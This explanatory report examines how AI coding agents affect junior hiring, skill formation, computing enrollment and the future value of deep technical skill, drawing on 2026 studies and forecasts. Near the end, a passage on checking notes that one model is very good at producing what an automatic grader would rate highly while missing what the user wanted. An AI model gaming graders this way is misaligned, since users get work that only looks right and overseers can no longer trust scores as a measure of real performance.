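In the third case, the master stops taking trainees if teaching one costs $250,000. Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) describes the same effect at a law firm, where junior lawyers who start on advanced work finish their training sooner, so the partners have less time to profit from them.

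Pay gives a rough estimate of how much more experienced software engineers produce than new ones. Senior engineers at ordinary American employers earn about 1.7 times as much as entry-level ones, and Google's staff engineers earn a little over 2.5 times as much as its new graduates. Both ratios are below 2.718, which suggests that training is at risk. But pay probably varies less than output does, so the output ratios could be higher.

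The model also fits programming less well than law. Junior programmers earn good salaries, and people can learn a lot of programming without a master, from courses or their own projects. The model applies best to skills that people can hardly learn outside a job, such as running a payment system for millions of customers.

### What people learn when AI writes the code

Even juniors who find jobs may learn less from them if AI does the work. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this with 52 developers who had never used Trio, a set of ready-made Python code for programs that do several things at once. The developers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, including writing a timer that kept printing the seconds while other parts of the program ran. A randomly chosen half could use an AI chat assistant that could see their code and write the full answer. Everyone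 then took a 27-point quiz without AI.

The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those without AI. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. The gap in scores was largest on debugging questions. People without AI had run into more errors and fixed them by themselves, which probably taught them more.

The results also varied with how people used the assistant.

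| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |

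People who asked the AI only about concepts learned about as much as those who worked without it. But the groups were tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the more curious ones may have learned more anyway. More than half of the participants had at least seven years of coding experience, so the trial is better evidence about learning a new tool than about learning to program. The quiz came right after the tasks, so it didn't measure what anyone remembered a month later.

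Shen and Tamkin expected agents to do more harm than a chat assistant, because people have to think less about what to ask an agent. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent by giving 54 computer science students 50 minutes to build a web version of tic-tac-toe with a larger board and different rules. Some had an agent that edited their code. The others had a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

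Students with the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements. They then scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower than the other students on twelve questions about their own code. In a final task, everyone had to add features, such as a reset button, with only the chatbot's help. The agent group did slightly better, but only because they started with better code. Among students whose first versions were equally good, those who had used the agent did worse.

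The comprehension gap appeared in three of the four kinds of question. It did not appear in questions about how the website would behave if a piece of its code changed, which are arguably the closest to an engineer's work. So the agent may affect practical understanding less than the overall gap suggests.

With an AI coding agent, students who knew little about web programming built websites as good as those of students who knew more, but they understood their websites less well. An employer looking only at the finished work couldn't tell the two groups apart. Students knew they understood less with the agent and still preferred it.

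### Juniors and seniors on how they learn

For *Who Will Become the Next Senior?*, Yu and Moon (2026) interviewed eight students or recent graduates and six experienced engineers in South Korea. Most of the engineers said they now used AI to do work they would once have given to juniors. One startup founder had let many juniors go and noticed no effect on output. He doubted a junior could do anything better than a Claude subscription costing 100,000 won (roughly $70) a month. An engineer at a large company disagreed, saying juniors there did much the same work as before, with AI added.

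The students described losing practice even before their first job. One wanted to do assignments without AI but gave up because classmates who used it were getting nearly perfect scores. He got the same grade in two similar courses but felt he had learned much more in the one where he relied less on AI. Students may find AI hard to avoid even in an experiment. In Shen and Tamkin's first two pilot studies, 25% to 35% of participants told to work without AI used it anyway.

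Yu and Moon recruited from their own networks, so their 14 interviews can't show how common these experiences are. Feng, Yun and Wang (2026) found a similar problem in *From Junior to Senior*, a study of ten junior and ten senior engineers in the United States. On unfamiliar tasks, juniors swung between relying too much on AI and avoiding it, while seniors used judgment they had built up before AI. Juniors still turned to colleagues to understand how a system worked and why.

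None of this evidence measures the skills of a whole generation. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, points out that usage records show what people do with AI but not what they could do without it, and that experiments cover only small groups. There is fairly good evidence that people learn less over an hour or two when AI does their work, but nobody has yet followed junior engineers for the five years or so it takes to become senior.

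### Falling enrollment

American students are also turning away from computing. In the fall of 2025, four-year colleges had about 606,000 undergraduates in computer and information sciences, 8.1% fewer than a year earlier, according to the National Student Clearinghouse's *The Changing Landscape of Postsecondary Education* (2026). Graduate enrollment fell 14.0%, to about 190,000. The undergraduate count presumably includes many programs outside the narrower computer science count that MarketWatch used.

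This fall's 12.4% drop brings the decline at four-year colleges to almost a fifth in two years. Enrollment also fell 12.3% at two-year colleges and 10.4% among graduate students, according to preliminary figures from the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center. But total undergraduate enrollment rose 0.6% this fall, and enrollment in health majors at four-year colleges rose 6.2%.

Total enrollment in computer science master's programs fell by about 26% in 2025. AI is not the only cause, since the Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* attributes part of the drop to visa and immigration problems.

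The number of computer science graduates is only starting to fall. Bensen (2026) reported in *Fewer computer science students graduate from Stanford. What comes next?* that Stanford awarded 70 fewer bachelor's degrees in computer science in 2026, a drop of almost 14%, after the record graduating classes of 2025. MarketWatch (2026) reported that Carleton College in Minnesota has 73 seniors majoring in computer science but only 34 juniors.

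For now, the number of junior jobs limits the supply of future experts more than the number of graduates does. Someone deterred from studying computer science this fall would otherwise have graduated in about 2030 and become a senior engineer in about 2035.

### Will senior engineers become scarce?

Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026) argues that firms save money by not training juniors and expect to hire experienced people later. If every firm does this, there will be nobody to hire. No firm can solve the problem alone, because rivals can hire away the people it trains. The article predicts that the shortage will show in about 20 years, as today's experts retire.

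In *Pyramids, Diamonds, and Oscillations*, Friebel, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a model in which the shortage is temporary. For example, suppose a senior does twice as much work as a junior. Every five years, 40% of seniors leave and 40% of juniors become seniors. AI then makes everyone 50% more productive, and the firm has no extra work for them.

| | Seniors | Juniors |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 100 |
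| When AI arrives | 100 | 0 |
| Five years later | 60 | 80 |
| Ten years later | 68 | 64 |
| Eventually | 67 | 67 |

At first the seniors can do all the work, so the firm hires no juniors. Five years later it has too few seniors and hires more juniors than it will eventually need. Friebel and colleagues call the people who looked for their first job during the hiring freeze a "lost cohort". The next cohort benefits from the shortage.

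The recovery depends on juniors still learning. If heavy use of AI meant that only 20% of them became seniors every five years, the firm in the example would end up with 50 seniors and 100 juniors. If AI helped them learn so well that 60% became seniors, the firm would end up with 75 seniors and 50 juniors.

A shortage would also grow slowly. Suppose engineers work for 25 years after becoming senior, so 4% of them need replacing each year. If 20% fewer people than usual become senior each year, there would be about 3% fewer senior engineers after four years and 8% fewer after ten. If engineers instead leave senior work after only ten years, the drop would be 8% after four years and 20% after ten. Many people hired during the 2020–2021 boom are just now gaining enough experience for senior jobs, which makes a general shortage before 2030 less likely.

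The dot-com bust is a rough precedent. The number of new computer science majors halved between 2000 and 2007, which should have reduced the supply of senior engineers in the mid-2010s. The best-paying companies competed fiercely for engineers then, but average developer pay barely outpaced inflation. Immigrants and career changers probably filled much of the gap. They could do so again, although career changers also need entry-level programming jobs to get started.

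Having fewer senior engineers would not cause a shortage if employers also wanted fewer. The firm in the example ends up with a third fewer seniors than it started with and has all it needs. But agents have increased the amount of code that people must check, and most of the recent growth in software job postings has been in senior roles. If cheaper software leads customers to buy much more of it, demand for people who can judge it could outlast the current hiring slump.

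AI could also prevent a shortage by teaching. A study by the education researcher Benjamin Bloom found that students with their own tutor did about two standard deviations better than those in ordinary classes, and AI could give everyone a tutor. But Brookings argues that students ask for answers, not hints, and that a product that withheld answers would lose customers. Anthropic notes, however, that Claude Code and ChatGPT already have optional learning modes. Employers could require juniors to use them, or have seniors review juniors' prompts along with their code, as Feng and colleagues suggest. Governments could share the cost, as Singapore does by refunding up to 90% of wages during certified training. So far there is little evidence that AI helps programmers learn faster than they would on their own, but most of them aren't using it as a tutor.

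Agents may also learn to do senior work before the missing juniors would have become senior. A graduate whom nobody hired in 2023 would have become senior in about 2028. Brookings expects a shortage in the 2040s, but that requires agents to still need expert supervision after nearly two more decades of progress. A shortage around 2030 would require them to need it for only a few more years, but it would not be large unless junior hiring falls much further, because too few people will have missed their training by then.

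## Whether deep technical skill keeps its value as agents improve

As of December 2026, coding agents often finish tasks that would take a skilled engineer a day or more. These tasks involve many decisions, such as how to store the data or what to do when another system fails to reply, and the agent makes most of the small ones itself. What experienced engineers can charge for depends increasingly on the work that agents leave undone. People disagree about how much of that work will remain in five or ten years.

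### Deciding, executing and delivering

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, divide software work into three layers. Deciding means framing the problem, specifying what the program should do, and planning. Executing means designing and writing the program. Delivering means testing it, fitting it into existing systems, maintaining it and taking responsibility for it. They argue that AI has already compressed the executing layer, and that better models alone won't compress the other two.

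Suppose a hospital wants a program to schedule its nurses. Somebody has to find out whether a nurse may work two nights in a row, and the answer may differ between the law, the union contract and the head of the ward. An agent can then write the program in an afternoon, but somebody still has to make sure it works with the payroll system and take responsibility if a ward has no nurses.

Their main evidence is the GitHub data, in which the amount of code grew far faster than the number of finished releases. They also cite SWE-chat, a collection of coding sessions that open-source developers chose to share. Developers kept only 44% of the agents' code from those sessions in their saved changes. Code that agents wrote unsupervised introduced security holes at nine times the rate of code that people wrote alone. Developers asked agents to explain existing code (19% of requests) more often than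 to write new code (13%).

The 44% figure is less serious than it looks, because an agent can replace a discarded draft in a minute. The security figure is better evidence that someone competent still has to check the work. But these numbers describe agents from 2025 and early 2026, so they show that deciding and delivering are bottlenecks now, but don't show whether that will last.

Even so, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to continue a decades-old trend of "further devaluing purely technical skills". Their example is computer programmers, a shrinking occupation whose work is mostly execution. Its average pay nonetheless kept pace with developers' pay in the 2010s.

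### Do human decisions keep moving upward?

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that agents will take over more decisions as they improve. But they argue that people will still have just as much to decide. Once AI can make a decision, making it well no longer gives a company an advantage over its rivals, so people move on to higher-level decisions. They see no limit to this process because software keeps getting more complex.

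The weakest step in the argument requires new decisions to appear at least as fast as agents take over old ones. Suppose an engineering team makes 100 decisions a week. If agents take over 80% of all decisions, the total has to grow to 500 before people are making 100 again. At 95%, it has to grow to 2,000. Software did grow that much in the past, but it took decades, and the tools available then couldn't make decisions.

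The higher-level decisions may also need different skills. If agents choose the database and people choose which hospital departments to serve first, a good hospital administrator might choose better than a good engineer. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that non-programmers will take over. They point out that people expected early programming languages such as FORTRAN, COBOL and SQL to let everyone program, which never happened. However, COBOL users still had to work out every step of the program, and agents now do much of that work.

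In their argument about delivery, Narayanan and Kapoor say the outer layers have resisted AI for reasons other than its limited abilities. But they also say that teams have to test and understand an agent's code because today's AI is so unreliable. That unreliability is a limit on AI's abilities, and AI could become more reliable.

Narayanan and Kapoor's fallback argument is that society can choose to keep people accountable through law and shared norms, whatever AI can do. That could well protect jobs, but it protects deep technical skill only if the accountable person has to understand the code. They compare the future engineer to a crane operator, who controls the machine that does the heavy lifting. Crane operators need skill but not the strength to lift the load themselves, so engineers who supervise AI may likewise not need the skill to write the code themselves.

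### Forecasts that AI will decide and check too

*We are all Product Engineers now* (2026), an essay on the site Seldo.com, leaves humans only the first of the three layers, finding out what people want, which it argues nobody can automate. It considers agents mediocre at reviewing, testing and running software today, but assumes they will learn to do all of it, since nothing about that work stops them. It also assumes that people's need for software is unlimited. If both assumptions hold, software developers keep well-paid jobs, but most of their current deep technical knowledge stops mattering.

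Other forecasts imply that people will keep no advantage over AI. In November, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) predicted in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier this year, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away.

Progress in mathematics was a major reason. In 2024, AI models could barely solve problems from high-school competitions. This autumn, one took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven that each carried a $1 million reward. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that AI is automating proofs, but there is little evidence that it can ask powerful questions or open new fields. Patel replies that AI solved the prize problem without that ability, and that AI research needs it even less than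 mathematics does. Researchers at a laboratory mostly need to know whether a new training recipe gives better results, which they can measure.

Patel also reports that, by Anthropic's own account, Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. At OpenAI, the 10% of researchers who used internal coding agents most increased their use from about $1,000 a day to over $7,000 over the summer. These figures are better evidence of how much researchers rely on agents than of what the agents achieve.

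This forecast holds for an ordinary engineer only if AI automates AI research and the resulting systems then master work that is much harder to measure, such as scheduling nurses. Patel does not think current models can master such work. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) rejects the idea that a system like GPT-6 can already automate all white-collar work, because models still lack basic learning abilities that people have.

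Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that the first step leads so quickly to the second. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a discussion Patel hosted, he gave a 10–20% chance that AI will speed up its own development that much within three years with a fixed stock of computing power. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

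Erdil's median date of 2040 is soon enough to matter to anyone choosing a career. Someone who graduates at 22 in 2027 will be 35 by then. Reaching staff engineer takes about nine years, which would leave about four years at that level. But a median implies even odds that AI will take longer than that to be able to do everything, and particular skills could lose their value long before it can.

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) leaves some room for the faster forecasts. He says thinking of AI as an ordinary technology works unless something like AI improving itself causes a sudden break. Even then, he argues, no single laboratory achievement would put everyone out of work at once.

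### Rare skills that agents have already acquired

Decompiling video games, once a rare programming skill, became common within months. A publisher sells the finished game as machine instructions and keeps the source code private. Hobbyists decompile an old game such as Super Mario 64, meaning they reconstruct its source code, to run it on a PC, modify it or look for glitches. In "matching" decompilation, a volunteer writes code for one small piece of the game, compiles it into machine instructions, compares the result with the original and revises the code until the two match.

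Decompiling a moderately large game used to take a group of active volunteers years. Recent models such as GPT-6 Astra have made the work far easier. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026) reports that on October 15, 2026, the administrator of decomp.dev, a website that tracked decompilation projects, announced that it was closing because AI had broken the community. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026) explains that the task suits agents because a computer can check the result against the original. An agent can therefore keep guessing and comparing all night without a person checking its progress.

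The administrator said that agents speed up the work greatly "with the right guidance, human input, and code reviews". People with an AI subscription who gave the agents little guidance were releasing what the administrator called half-baked ports that barely worked. Comparing the code with the original shows that it does the same thing, but not that a person can read it or that the game will run well on another machine, and the work still went wrong in both of those respects. The case shows how fast a skill can stop being scarce, but it gives no evidence about wages because the hobbyists were mostly unpaid.

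Agents have also outdone experts at some of the most difficult technical work. The Fourier transform breaks a signal, such as a sound recording, into the frequencies it contains, and programs that handle sound, images and phone signals use it constantly. Since the 1960s, the best known methods had needed about n log n steps for a signal with n measurements. In October 2026, OpenAI published AI-generated algorithms that need very slightly fewer, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). According to Andreas Maier's *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims...* (2026), OpenAI established in November that the minimum in the standard theoretical model is about n√(log n) steps.

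For a million measurements, n log n is about 20 million and n√(log n) is about 4.5 million. These formulas leave out constant factors, so the discovery may not make phones any faster. But people had asked the question decades earlier, and it is the kind of problem they have in mind when they say that deep expertise will be the last skill to lose its value. The November result comes with a proof written in Lean, a language in which a program verifies every step, so here too a computer could check the answer.

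### Choosing what to research

AI does much worse on TASTE, a test of choosing between proposals for AI safety research. To build it, Baig, Joren and Benton (*TASTE*, 2026) had experienced researchers score proposals written by an AI model, then discuss their disagreements and revise their scores. They kept 92 pairs on which the researchers felt confident, and estimate that another researcher would agree with the preferred choice 77% of the time. The best model, Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Sarah Wang reran the test in November with newer models, and two scored near chance and one below it (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*, 2026).

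With only 92 pairs, somebody guessing at random would usually score between 40% and 60%. So there is little evidence that any of these models did better than guessing, and the lower scores in November don't show that newer models are worse. The gap between the models and the human researchers is too large to put down to chance. However, the right answer in this test is whichever proposal the researchers preferred. Nobody carried out both proposals to see which taught them more, so a model with better judgment than the researchers would lose marks when it disagreed with them.

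Another test of research judgment gives nearly the opposite result. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared AI models with 24 experts from organizations including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, using eight problems in AI development, such as choosing training data. Each expert or model decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. A separate coding agent, the same for everyone, wrote and ran the code, so programming skill made no difference. Everyone could use up to 40 hours of computing time on one powerful chip.

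The best model tested, Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempt at each problem. If the expert needed all 40 hours to reach a given score, the model typically needed about 17. The margin of error runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the model was probably more efficient, but possibly not by much. It cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts.

This result counts against the idea that decisions are inherently hard to automate, because choosing an experiment is a fairly high-level decision. But Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems in advance and deliberately made them easy to check, with a numerical score that came back quickly. Deciding which problem to fund is a different task, closer to what TASTE measures.

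How fast models are improving at this depends on the measure. Since December 2025 their efficiency in computing time has doubled about every three months. Their final scores relative to the experts' have doubled only about every 15 months, with no sign of speeding up. The first trend matters to an AI company that is short of chips, while the second matters more to an employer that wants the best possible result and can wait a few days for it.

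### Is ease of checking the explanation?

In all these cases, AI did well where a computer could tell a good answer from a bad one.

| Task | How to tell whether the answer is good | How AI did |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild a game's source code | Compile it and compare it with the original | Far faster than volunteers |
| Find a faster Fourier transform | Have a program verify the proof | Found what experts had missed |
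| Choose experiments for a set problem | Run them and look at the score | 2.3 times as efficient as the experts' best |
| Choose between safety proposals | Ask researchers, who often disagree | 60% at best, with 50% for guessing |

Difficulty doesn't explain this pattern, because hardly anyone could have found the new Fourier algorithms, while many working researchers could take the TASTE test. Neither does the division into deciding, executing and delivering, since the last two rows are both decisions.

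GPT-6.2 Astra provides the clearest comparison because the same model took both tests, so differences between models can't explain the conflicting results. It scored below chance on TASTE, yet it now has the best score on TasteVal, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Mowshowitz warns that some leaked information may have helped its TasteVal score, and mentions another critic who sees serious problems with the test.

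Checking could help in two ways. An agent that can check its own work can try again until it succeeds, as with the games. Companies can also train models on tasks that a computer can score, by having a model make many attempts and reinforcing whatever earned a high score. Results in physics suggest that this training matters too. *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)* (Tabarrok, 2026) describes a test of 50 unpublished research problems that would each take a world expert up to a day. GPT-6 Astra got 98% of them right for less than $3 per problem. It had no answer key to compare its attempts with, although it could run calculations to test its reasoning.

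If the second way matters, a skill can be at risk even when each new problem is hard to check, as long as agents can train on many similar problems with known answers.

These tasks differ in more than ease of checking. The games and the Fourier transform had a precise goal, whereas a good safety proposal has to be important, feasible and original, and researchers weigh these qualities differently. In TasteVal, models could also learn from one experiment before choosing the next, while in TASTE they made a single choice. A fairer test would use decisions with a measurable result and have the model choose before seeing it. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) does this with software tasks. The model chooses between two possible next steps, and the one that led to the better outcome counts as correct. If models choose well there but still fail on TASTE, they probably lack a clear standard rather than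 judgment in general.

A check can also be easy to pass for the wrong reasons. The administrator of decomp.dev complained about people using large amounts of AI just to raise a project's completion percentage. Mowshowitz finds that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, and is very good at producing what an automatic grader would rate highly. With such an agent, choosing the right check is very important.

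### The skills most at risk

The programming skills most at risk are those whose results a computer can check against a clear target. One example is translating a program from an old language to a new one, because the new program's output can be compared with the old one's. Others include making slow code faster, fixing a fault that a test can reproduce, and inventing algorithms. Some of these skills take many years to master. Few engineers can make a database search run ten times faster, but it is easy to check whether an agent has done so by timing the search and confirming that it still returns the same results.

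In security work, skill at finding individual weaknesses is likely to lose value, because an agent can prove it has found a way into a system by getting in. Proving that a system has no weaknesses left is harder, so a bank, for example, will still want someone whose judgment on that it trusts.

Skills look safer when their results arrive late or can't be compared with an alternative. A company that splits its program into three services won't know for a few years whether they are easy to change, and it won't have built the other version to compare. Models also have few records of such decisions and their results to train on. Other skills in this group include working out what a hospital needs from its software and noticing that the tests never cover the night the clocks change. These skills depend on knowing the software, the business or both. Hong's finding that no model met Epoch AI's standard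 for an employee suggests that agents still lack much of this knowledge.

The safer group will probably shrink, because firms can turn judgment into checks a computer can run. A payments company might depend on one engineer who can tell from reading a change that it will fail under heavy traffic. If that engineer builds a system that replays the traffic from last year's busiest day against every new version, an agent can use it to test its own changes. Building the system takes deep skill, since the engineer has to know which failures to look for. The company may pay very well for that work, but it needs the engineer's opinion less often once the system is running.
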